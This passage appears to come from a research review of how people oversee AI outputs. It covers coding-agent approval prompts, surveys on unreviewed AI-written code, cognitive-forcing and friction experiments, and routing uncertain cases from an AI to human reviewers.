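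Devin, another coding agent, asks users to approve a plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This puts the decision at the point where Claude Code's users seem most willing to say no, although approving a plan doesn't ensure that each later command is safe. The same paper found that most approval prompts in commercial tools show a raw command on a single line, and some tools ask "Allow this action?" with no context.

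GitHub's coding agent limits the damage a mistake can do. Salerno and colleagues note that it can save its work to a separate branch but can't change a project's main version directly. A person can then review the whole change once it's finished and make one decision about it, and a mistake before that point is easy to discard. This doesn't help with commands that affect things outside the project, which may be impossible to undo.

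### How carefully programmers say they check

Surveys of programmers support the usage data, though people may overstate how careful they are. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 people before a usability test. Three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts.

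Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Users who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to do this as everyone else (61% compared with 67%, a difference well within chance).

Respondents who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear about more problems and also approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported checking six of the seven types of action less closely than other developers did.

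People who inspected diffs, which show the lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without checking. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but careful people may also be more inclined to read diffs. The sample wasn't representative, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate and suspiciously fast ones.

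### AI-written code that nobody reads closely

Programmers also skip checks on the code itself. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 96% of developers said they didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project, according to TechRadar's *Devs don't trust AI code*. In the same survey, 38% found AI code harder to review than their colleagues' code, and 61% said it often looked right when it wasn't, according to ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’*. The effort of checking is therefore one likely reason developers rely on code they don't fully trust.

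Other surveys from 2026 seem to differ on how much AI code goes unread. In a study by the monitoring company New Relic, most teams often released AI code without checking it line by line, according to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) reported on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Six in ten contributors said they went through AI code line by line and tested it fully before submitting it, and very few admitted to sending it unchecked. Open-source contributors submit work in public to maintainers who may reject it, which could make them more careful, or at least more reluctant to admit skipping checks.

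Survey questions also differ in whether they measure review or understanding, and a team can review all its AI-written code without fully understanding it. Inc. Russia reported on a survey of 377 engineers and managers by LeadDev, a publisher for software teams. Of those surveyed, 82% said that staff manually reviewed most or all AI-written code, but 58% said that reviewers understood only its general purpose and not every detail. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports that 81% of teams surveyed by the testing company TestMu AI had merged AI code that they didn't fully understand.

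Review time is rising, so laziness alone doesn't explain the problem. Computer Weekly's *Software developers shift to AI code reviewers* reported that 81% of 700 developers and managers surveyed by Harness, a software delivery company, spent more time reviewing AI code than before. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what agents produce. Many of these surveys come from companies that sell ways to check code, and all of them rely on self-reports. None measured how many errors reviewers missed, which requires auditing the code, as described in "Reviewing a random sample of outputs".

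Some teams now also use AI to check code. In LeadDev's survey, 47% said their companies had AI agents check code that the same systems had written, which is not an independent check. TestMu AI found that teams using one model to grade another's code were more likely to ship code they didn't understand (29% compared with 15%). The AI grader may have made people less careful, but teams with more AI code than they can read also have the most reason to use an AI grader.

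## Extra steps before accepting an AI answer

Almost all the developers in Sonar's survey distrusted AI-written code, yet fewer than half always checked it. If distrust isn't enough to make people check, a designer can add friction to the interface that makes them think about the task before or while they see the AI's answer. This is called cognitive forcing. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to medicine and aviation, where it took the form of checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules that a doctor must consider another explanation before settling on a diagnosis.

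An extra step can reduce over-reliance without improving discrimination, if it simply makes people reject more right answers along with the wrong ones.

### Three ways to hold back a suggestion

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested cognitive forcing with AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace an ingredient to cut carbohydrates while keeping a similar flavour. Some worked alone, and the rest got suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

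The researchers built three forcing designs. With the on-request design, people saw the AI's suggestion only if they asked for it. With the decide-first design, they chose a replacement themselves, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. With the waiting design, the suggestion appeared after a delay. Other participants saw the suggestion straight away, with simple information meant to help them judge it.

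People using the forcing designs followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion straight away. But users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A company that chose a design by asking users which they liked could easily drop the one that worked best.

The forcing designs also helped participants more if they scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In Shaw and Nave's laboratory experiment, high scorers opened the chatbot less often. Cognitive forcing may therefore be least helpful to the people most likely to rely on the AI.

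The main finding concerns wrong suggestions, so it does not by itself show that people became better at telling good advice from bad. The decide-first design in particular could make people stick to their first answer whether or not the AI's is better. The medical evidence that Spitzer and colleagues cited, in which late suggestions did little for doctors, is consistent with this. Deciding first protects people from bad advice, but it may also lead them to reject some good advice. Most of the reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also had people decide first, so they may understate how often people accept wrong answers when nothing makes them think first.

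Adding a delay is the easiest extra step to build, but it can make an answer look better. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people a chatbot that began its answers after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did, and participants often took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating. The length of the wait did not change how people used the chatbot.

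Tan and colleagues did not test whether longer waits led people to accept more mistakes. Their participants were also waiting for help with writing and advice, whereas Buçinca's could see the whole problem and work on it during the delay. A pause is more likely to help if the user has something to work out in the meantime.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Choosing a meal ingredient is a small decision with one suggestion to judge, but chatbots now often present a plan of several steps followed by a long draft, and the user has to decide whether the whole approach makes sense. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions that force people to think about the plan help them notice when something is wrong with it.

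Their 214 participants each reviewed five pieces of AI-assisted writing, including an analysis of product reviews and a tidied-up version of council minutes. Each piece came with the AI's plan and the draft based on it. In three of the five, the researchers had planted an error in the plan (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered the forcing questions, rated it again and wrote feedback. The researchers then read the feedback to see who had caught the errors.

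One group had to pick at least one step of the AI's plan and work out the assumptions behind it. Another group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, neither of which had a right answer, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

The group that examined assumptions over-relied least, and the "what if" group over-relied most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The assumptions group also under-relied least, as expected if the questions help people tell correct AI answers from wrong ones instead of just making them suspicious. But the differences in under-reliance were not significant, so this is only weak evidence.

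A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, seems to contradict the first. It puts the assumptions group last for accuracy.

| Group | People | Adjusted accuracy as published | Accuracy if the scoring was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | 45 | 33% | 67% |
| **Both kinds of question** | 59 | 42% | 58% |
| **No questions** | 60 | 52% | 48% |
| **"What if"** | 50 | 58% | 42% |

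The most likely explanation is that the adjusted analysis counted mistakes as successes. It ranks the groups in exactly the reverse order of the unadjusted results. It also shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, while the unadjusted results show them doing worse. If the scoring was reversed, the assumptions questions raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points over no questions. Even then, the gap is statistically significant in only one of the paper's two tests of it.

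Dropouts are another reason for caution. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the groups in rotation, so the groups must have started at about the same size. Since 60 people finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group, at least 15 or so left the assumptions group. Those who stayed may have been the more patient reviewers. The burden of the questions can't fully explain the dropouts, though, because the group with both kinds of question lost hardly more people than the control group.

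Participants rated the combination of both kinds of question as the most helpful, although it reduced over-reliance no more than the assumptions questions alone. They rated the "what if" question slightly above the assumptions question, which worked best, but that gap could be due to chance. In separate interviews, 12 people tried both kinds, and six preferred the assumptions question while four preferred "what if". The conflict between what people like and what works is therefore weaker here than in the meal experiment.

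The question about assumptions may have suited the task better than the "what if" question. One interviewee who was unsure how to start checking a draft went back to a step of the plan and realised that the AI had assumed access to information it did not have. It takes more effort to imagine how a failed step would affect all the later ones, and one participant said that this "interrupted my thought process". Most interviewees asked to consider "what if" ended up judging whether the plan was sensible, which is much the same as examining its assumptions.

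Unlike Buçinca and colleagues, Ghosh and colleagues found no clear sign that the questions helped reflective people more. Their study used only writing tasks, and each faulty plan contained only one error. The findings might not apply to a coding agent's plan, where an error may be a technical step that the user doesn't understand.

### Friction in every exchange

Forcing questions that appear once per document are a mild interruption. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested designs that change every exchange with the chatbot. In a single session of about an hour, 24 people each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. They wrote one with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI, and six with the designs below.

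| Design | What the user had to do | Rise in sense of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| **Elenchus** | Answer the chatbot's questions, since it gave no answers | 2.25 |
| **Think Multiplier** | Write at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long | 1.92 |
| **Less is More** | Work with one sentence at a time | 1.38 |
| **Timer Lockout** | Move a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds | 1.21 |
| **User Echo** | Draft a reply before seeing the chatbot's | 1.04 |
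| **Hold Reveal** | Hold down four keys to see the reply | 1.00 |

The last column shows how much more people agreed that the writing felt like their own than they did with the ordinary chatbot, which averaged 2.00 on a five-point scale. Writing without AI raised the rating by 2.71 points, more than any of the designs did.

All six designs raised people's workload and added time. A paragraph took about 3.2 minutes with the ordinary chatbot, about 3.4 minutes longer with Think Multiplier, and about 3 minutes longer with Elenchus. On average, people were slower with every design than when they wrote without AI, so for such a short task, the friction used up all the time the chatbot saved.

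Some of the extra effort went into thinking about the topic. Most of the designs helped people remember more of what they had written than the ordinary chatbot did, and Elenchus produced the largest gain. On a scale from 0 to 1, recall was 0.38 after using the ordinary chatbot, 0.78 after using Elenchus and 0.88 after writing alone. People who had used Elenchus or Less is More were also better at picking out their own sentence from similar ones.

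User Echo, which resembles the decide-first design in the meal experiment, did not clearly improve recall. It was the least frustrating design, and some participants liked that the chatbot asked for their view first. But after they gave it, the chatbot still supplied finished prose that they could adopt. Answering first makes people think about the question, but it doesn't necessarily make them read the AI's reply closely.

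The designs that hid the reply had a similar weakness. Participants using Timer Lockout and Hold Reveal worked to get the text back, and some asked for shorter replies they could read before the text disappeared. One person using Think Multiplier padded requests with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier text. Participants found these workarounds within minutes of first using the design.

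Chen and Gero measured how involved people felt, how well they remembered their work and how long it took. They did not plant wrong answers, and the topics needed no factual knowledge, so the study can't show whether any of the six designs would help a reviewer catch mistakes. With only 24 participants, the comparisons between designs are also rough. The results are most useful for seeing how people respond to friction that doesn't suit them. For example, one participant who had already settled on an argument and wanted supporting facts found Elenchus's endless questions frustrating. Several participants wanted to turn friction on and off as the task changed, but this would also let people turn it off when they most needed it.

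### Writing first, then unlocking the AI

Engage-to-Unlock is a design that stops an AI from writing text until the user has made a start. The question behind it is whether people carry anything over from that early effort to a later check. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested the design with 398 people who wrote a short essay on the four-day working week from four source summaries.

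At first, the assistant could guide people with questions and suggestions but would not write for them. It could write for them once an AI classifier judged that their essay contained a position and at least one argument for it. Other participants had an ordinary chatbot from the start, or no AI at all. A further group had the same restricted assistant, but each person's unlock time was matched to that of someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group, whatever they had written. This timed group makes it possible to separate the effect of starting the essay from the effect of delay.

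Afterwards, without AI help, everyone judged eight AI-written passages based on the same sources. Four either misreported the evidence or drew conclusions it didn't support. The detection rates below are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

| | Ordinary chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock | Timed unlock | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 98 | 107 | 94 | 99 |
| **Time writing the essay** | 23.3 min | 28.0 min | 27.6 min | 22.6 min |
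| **Time judging passages** | 22.2 min | 17.4 min | 20.3 min | 21.0 min |
| **Total time** | 45.5 min | 45.4 min | 47.9 min | 43.6 min |
| **Flawed passages detected** | 49% | 49% | 53% | 45% |

Engage-to-Unlock users spent about 4.8 minutes longer on the essay than people with the ordinary chatbot and about 4.8 minutes less on the passages, so their total time was the same. They reported more effort but no more frustration, and they sent the assistant more than twice as many messages. On average, 27% of their essay text came word for word from the AI, compared with 47% in the ordinary chatbot group.

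However, Engage-to-Unlock users were no better at spotting flaws. They caught 209 of the 428 flawed passages they saw, and ordinary chatbot users caught 192 of 392, about half in each group. When Engage-to-Unlock users did notice a flaw, they were more likely to say correctly whether the problem lay in the evidence or the reasoning (90% compared with 78%). Across all flawed passages, they noticed the flaw and identified its type correctly in 44% of cases, compared with 38% for chatbot users, a difference that could be due to chance.

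The gain is speed without a loss of accuracy. Su and colleagues suggest that people who develop their own position first understand the material better and so need less time to judge what an AI writes about it. That doesn't fully explain the gain, because people who wrote the entire essay themselves should then have been quick too, but they took 21 minutes, about as long as people with the ordinary chatbot. Something about using a guiding assistant may matter more than starting alone, or people who had spent longer on the essay may have been keener to finish.

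The comparison with the timed group is less reliable than the others. Su and colleagues recruited that group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and a software fault kept the writing mode locked for 14 of its 94 members. Of the 60 who got the writing mode, 38 had not yet written a position and an argument when it unlocked, and 16 of those had written nothing. The timed group took significantly longer to judge the passages than the Engage-to-Unlock group, which gives some support to the idea that delay alone is not enough.

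### When the extra step falls on rejecting

The designs described so far add friction before the reviewer decides. Many review tools instead add work only after the reviewer rejects the AI's output. Accepting takes one click, while rejecting requires the reviewer to supply the right answer or write a reason.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this arrangement with 2,784 online workers who checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a report and a statement like "the 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The researchers had written the figures themselves. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect, and half also had to type the right value for any they marked incorrect.

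Everyone checked ten tables, and the scores cover the last seven, in which four figures were wrong and three were right. Having to supply a correction made people more likely to accept figures, whether right or wrong, so they missed more errors but wrongly flagged fewer correct figures. Their ability to tell right figures from wrong ones stayed about the same. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who only had to flag errors, and this difference disappeared in an analysis that accounted for participants' characteristics.

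This result is often bad for a product that relies on human review, because a missed error may do much more harm than a false alarm, but it also depends on how many of each there are. Suppose the requirement made people miss 6 percentage points more of the wrong figures and wrongly flag 8 points fewer of the right ones, which would leave accuracy unchanged in this experiment. Among 1,000 figures of which 50 were wrong, people would miss 3 more errors and raise 76 fewer false alarms. The time saved might not justify those three errors for a company that publishes emissions data, but it might for one that sorts routine documents.

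A short calculation shows why effort after the decision has this effect. Let $q$ be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that an output is wrong, $B$ the cost to the reviewer of accepting a wrong output, and $F$ the cost of flagging a right one. Let $r$ be the effort of rejecting and $a$ the effort of accepting. Rejecting is the better choice for the reviewer when

$$q > \frac{F + r - a}{B + F}$$

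If $B$ is 10, $F$ is 2 and neither choice takes effort, the reviewer should flag anything that seems at least 17% likely to be wrong. If rejecting takes one unit of effort, the threshold rises to 25%, and the reviewer no longer reports doubts between 17% and 25%. If accepting also takes one unit, the threshold returns to 17%. These changes in effort don't affect how well the reviewer can estimate $q$. Only a step that gives the reviewer new information, or makes them look at what is already there, can improve that estimate.

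The formula assumes a reviewer who weighs the trade-offs sensibly, which tired people may not do. It does match the pattern Beck and colleagues found, though, and it can help designers spot forms that favour the AI. For example, a form favours the AI if a loan officer has to write a justification for overruling its recommendation but not for following it. A designer could ask for a short reason in both cases, or in neither.

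Beck and colleagues recommend having some people only judge whether outputs are right and others correct the ones they flag. The judges then have no reason to avoid flagging, but the second team adds cost and has more false alarms to handle. Another option is to make everyone read the value from the table before they see the AI's figure, as in the decide-first design. This takes the same effort whether the AI is right or wrong, but the reviewer repeats the AI's work, so it makes sense only for outputs where a mistake would be serious.

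A workflow can also shift all the effort to accepting an answer. Requiring a source for each claim, an idea suggested by the judge's order in *Mata v. Avianca*, does this, so it should let fewer errors through but cause more false alarms.

### Bonuses, attitudes and missing knowledge

Beck and colleagues also offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%. The offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to either kind of mistake. This result is weak evidence that money never helps, because the bonus was small and most participants could not win it. Shaw and Nave's more successful bonus paid for every right answer and came with immediate feedback.

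Participants may also have been trying as hard as they could, and a forcing step can't supply knowledge that a reviewer lacks. They corrected 82% of figures with a misspelled or misread number and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when they had to understand the reporting rules to see the mistake. On one table, the AI's figure was right, but recognising this required knowledge of two ways to count emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

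Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants filled in a questionnaire about AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, while those who liked AI missed more errors. Participants who had not taken the questionnaire performed about as well as those who liked AI, so an ordinary group of online workers may be more trusting than a reviewer should be.

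The sceptics' advantage may come partly from the mix of tables. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, which rewards people who flag a lot, and the sceptics wrongly flagged more of the correct figures. If only 5% of the figures had been wrong, their false alarms could have outweighed the errors they caught. Hiring sceptics would also be an odd policy, since applicants could learn which answers get them the job. Beck and colleagues instead suggest a diverse group of reviewers, and warn that AI researchers who check their own systems may judge them too favourably.

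Early mistakes by the AI did not make people more careful. The first three figures were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the other half, yet the two groups performed about the same on the remaining tables. Participants had to notice the early errors themselves, so those who missed them could not learn from them.

### Time costs and lasting effects

The price of friction depends on how rare errors are. If an extra step takes $t$ seconds per output, a share $e$ of outputs are wrong, and the step raises the detection rate by $\Delta$, then each additional error caught costs

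$$\frac{t}{e\,\Delta}$$

seconds of the reviewers' time. A 30-second step that raises detection by 20 percentage points costs 50 minutes per extra error caught if 5% of outputs are wrong, and 12.5 minutes if 20% are. With a system that is right 99% of the time, the cost rises to more than four hours. Few teams would accept that for routine work, but it could be cheap for a drug dose or a change to a live database.

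Friction can also do harm when people are short of time. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) in which early access to a chatbot supported critical thinking under time pressure but could impair it when people had enough time. Making a rushed reviewer wait for an answer may leave less time to check it.

None of these experiments followed people beyond a single sitting, so there is no evidence yet that the benefits last. Beck and colleagues used only ten tables, and they suspect that in a longer task the burden of supplying corrections would lead people to miss more errors. People could also pay less attention to forcing questions over time, as programmers do with permission prompts. Ghosh and colleagues' participants usually examined more than the one required step, but only across five documents, and a person who faces the same question fifty times a week might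 click the first option.

A benefit might also disappear once the friction is removed. Su and colleagues removed the AI for the second task and found faster judgments, but that task came straight after the first and used the same sources. They say it is unclear whether the effect would persist or carry over to other unassisted work. To find out, a company could give the forcing step to a random half of its reviewers for several months, use planted errors to measure their detection rate each month, then remove the step and measure again.

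## Fact-checkers shown the AI's probability

Friction takes time even when the output is right. Showing a probability takes less of people's time and can direct their checking, but the probability has to be calibrated, meaning that answers shown at 80% are right about 80% of the time. People also have to respond to it, and they need to be able to improve on the AI's answer when the probability is low.

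### A number that changed reliance but not accuracy

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) gave 72 online workers descriptions of people from the 1994 US census and asked whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then chose between it and a machine-learning model's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

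Participants who saw the model's probability relied on the model more when its confidence was above 80%, and apparently a little less when it was below 60%. Those who didn't see it relied on the model about equally at every level. Yet seeing the probability made no measurable difference to how often participants' final answers were right.

Zhang and colleagues think people and the model found the same cases hard, which would explain why showing the model's confidence didn't make people's answers more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model was right 75% of the time, and the model did better at every level of confidence. When it was confident, most participants already agreed with it, so seeing its confidence changed few answers. When it was unsure, people who relied on their own judgment did no better. Each of the experiment's eight versions had only nine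 participants, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

### Comparing people with the AI at each probability

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) developed a way to measure where people do have something to add. In a 2024 experiment, analysed further in an August 2026 revision, online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web and learned the right answer after each statement. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct judgment, and accurate estimates also improved their chance of winning $20.

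Participants saw each statement with an AI's probability that it was true, which the paper calls $x$. To get $x$, the researchers asked GPT-4o, without web access, whether the statement was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "true" as its next word. They then grouped statements with similar scores and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its group. A company could calibrate its own AI the same way, but it would need a large set of outputs it already knows to be right or wrong.

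Let $V(x)$ be the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing $x$. Someone who simply followed the AI would answer "true" whenever $x$ was above 50% and "false" whenever it was below, and would be right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$. People add something wherever

$$V(x) > \max(x,\,1-x)$$

The researchers estimated $V$ from 1,501 people who each judged 30 statements.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people who saw the number |
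|---|---|---|
| **24%** | 76% | 73% |
| **50%** | 50% | 62% |
| **57%** | 57% | 64% |
| **81%** | 81% | 79% |

If the AI rates 100 statements 81% likely to be true, a person who answers "true" to all of them would get 81 right. Participants could do the same or look for more evidence, and they got about 79 right, two fewer than if they had always followed the AI. On 100 statements rated 50%, following the AI is no better than tossing a coin, and participants got 12 more right by doing their own work.

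Participants were more accurate than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and less accurate outside that range. Over all statements, they were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, so the averages alone might suggest that the participants contributed nothing.

### Why people overruled confident predictions

Someone who weighed the evidence properly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy its answer. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked whether participants gave too little weight to the AI or too much to their own research.

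Participants in the study mostly overrated their own research. Statements they called definitely false were true 29% of the time, and statements they called definitely true were false 16% of the time. A statistical model estimated that participants gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own information a weight of 1.6, where 1 is roughly what each source deserves.

Suppose a statement starts out equally likely to be true or false. The AI's evidence favours "true" by 4 to 1, and a person's own research favours "false" by 3 to 1. Together, the evidence favours "true" by 4 to 3, a probability of 57%. With the participants' weights, the AI's odds shrink to $4^{0.8}$, about 3.0, and the person's odds grow to $3^{1.6}$, about 5.8. The person therefore thinks the statement is only 34% likely to be true, and answers "false".

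Correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. Weighing everything correctly would have raised it by 2.2 points. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way.

An earlier study of professional radiologists found the opposite bias. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.87 and the AI's only 0.26. With those weights, a radiologist in the example above would put the chance of "true" at about 36% and make the same mistake for a different reason. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. If so, a hospital might show radiologists the AI's track record, while a fact-checking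 service might show its volunteers their own. But showing a track record may not be enough, since the fact-checking participants saw the right answer after every statement and were still overconfident.

Seeing the AI's probability also made participants work a little less. They spent about 44.6 seconds on each statement with it and 48.3 seconds without it, and used outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%. The drop in time was larger when the AI was confident, about seven seconds for statements it rated above 75%. The reduced effort did little harm overall, as the accuracy of what participants worked out for themselves fell by only 0.1 points across all statements, though it fell by 2.7 points for statements the AI rated below 25%.

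### Five ways to divide the work

In the second stage, Agarwal and colleagues tested five policies on 2,000 new participants. They had predicted each policy's accuracy from $V$, assuming that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability shown.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest** | The AI's probability | 74.9% |
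| **AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest** | No probability for the individual statement | 74.7% |
| **People decide everything** | One of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| **People decide everything** | The AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| **People decide everything** | No probability for the individual statement | 68.9% |

All five results were within 1.6 points of the predictions. The largest error was for people working without the AI's probability. They did better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also easier for people.

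The best policy gives each statement to whoever is more likely to get it right. The AI decides when its probability is below 33% or above 69%, where people tend to make good predictions worse, and people decide in between, where they are more accurate than the AI. This was 2.6 points more accurate than letting people decide everything with the AI's probability in view, and 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. It also cut the time people spent by more than half, to an average of about 20 seconds per statement, because they never saw the statements the AI decided.

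Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain statements made almost no difference (74.9% against 74.7%, well within chance), so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the work. The best program the researchers found for combining the AI's probability with participants' own assessments reached only 75.3%.

The three-level display did as well as the exact probability. The researchers call it "stoplight", but participants saw percentages, not colours or labels, so the result doesn't show that a red, amber and green display would work equally well. The benefit came from having some indication of the AI's confidence. If half of the statements are rated 24% and half 81%, people who see the ratings will get about 76% right, compared with about 63% for people who know only that the average is about 53%.

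The policy gives missed falsehoods and false alarms equal weight, and it treats a case as "confident" from 69%, where the AI is still wrong nearly a third of the time. A hospital or a bank might set a much stricter threshold, which would mean more work for its reviewers.

### What a stronger AI changes

The researchers also used $V$ to estimate what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements.

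| | GPT-4o, no web access | GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search |
|---|---|---|
| **AI decides everything** | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| **People decide everything, seeing the AI's probability** | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| **AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest** | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| **Share of statements sent to people** | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Letting people make every decision was slightly better than leaving everything to the AI with GPT-4o, but it would be 3.4 points worse with Sol. Under the best policy, people would still decide about one statement in seven, but this would add only about 0.4 points. When Sol is uncertain, its probabilities are mostly close to the limits of 33% and 69%, where people and the AI do about equally well.

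No one judged statements with Sol's help, so the estimates assume that a person shown "90%" responds the same way whichever model produced the number. People who know that a new model is much better might overrule it less often, which would narrow the gap.

Human judgment adds only a small gain, but the remaining errors could still do harm, and people would not see at least about half of Sol's errors. Out of 1,000 statements, Sol would get 136 wrong and send 139 to people. Its chance of being right on each of those 139 is between 50% and 69%, so they contain between 43 and 70 of its errors. The other 66 to 93 would be in statements that no person sees. Some of these are not real mistakes, since the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. Even so, a product that sends only low-confidence outputs to reviewers needs another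 way to find confident errors, such as the random checks in "Reviewing a random sample of outputs".

### Too little reliance here, too much elsewhere

Participants who overrule a confident AI seem to contradict Shaw and Nave's participants, who followed a chatbot's wrong answers about four times out of five. Part of the contradiction arises because over-reliance is measured only on the answers the AI gets wrong. Of the 100 statements rated 81%, 19 are false. Participants who got 79 right could have caught 7 of those 19 and wrongly rejected 9 of the 81 true ones. They would then have a high over-reliance rate, accepting 63% of the AI's wrong answers, yet they would have done better by following it every time. The paper doesn't report this split, so these numbers are only an example.

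*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that the same people relied on the AI both too much and too little. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced correct advice, yet they accepted most of the wrong advice. Making them more or less trusting would not have fixed this, because they were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

The tasks also differ in how much people know before they see the AI's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) covers 206 cases in which 27 people had first given a different answer from the AI's. They switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when least sure of their own, and 36% when most sure. Few people have a firm view on the colour of a film costume, so it makes sense that participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments mostly accepted the chatbot's answer.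 Agarwal's fact-checkers could search for evidence, and they put too much trust in what they found. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have taken.

People who can't check an AI's work may accept nearly all of it. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed participants recordings of an AI following a person's instructions to place puzzle pieces. Participants who saw only the AI's usual message, but not the piece it had chosen, accepted 78% of its wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Better descriptions and well-placed hedges helped, as "Uncertainty marked in chatbot answers" explains.

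Calibration also matters. Agarwal's AI gave a probability near 50% when it was very uncertain, so users could see when its guesses were least reliable. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the same kind of explanation for wrong answers as for right ones. People may also take agreement between AIs as a sign of confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, correct teams switched to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time, but more than 10% of the time when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer. Overall, the teams more often made the opposite mistake, failing to take correct advice 3.9% of the time when they could have.

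People can learn to interpret an AI's badly calibrated confidence if they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly predicted from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right. Their predictions improved even when the AI was overconfident or when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. Most office work doesn't provide this feedback, so people have much less chance to learn.

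Higher stakes probably explain less. Agarwal's participants had money at stake on each statement, which gave them as much reason to follow the AI when it was 90% sure as to look things up. The doctors in earlier experiments had professional training and still followed wrong advice. Stakes may affect how hard people try, but the benefit of extra effort depends on what they find and how well they weigh it.

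### Sending uncertain cases to people

Agarwal's best policy is a form of confidence-based routing, in which the AI decides the cases where its confidence is above some limit and passes the rest to people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of routing at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini, some of them inaccurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Online workers were right on 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

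On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Giving these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3% and took about a seventh of the work of checking every sentence.

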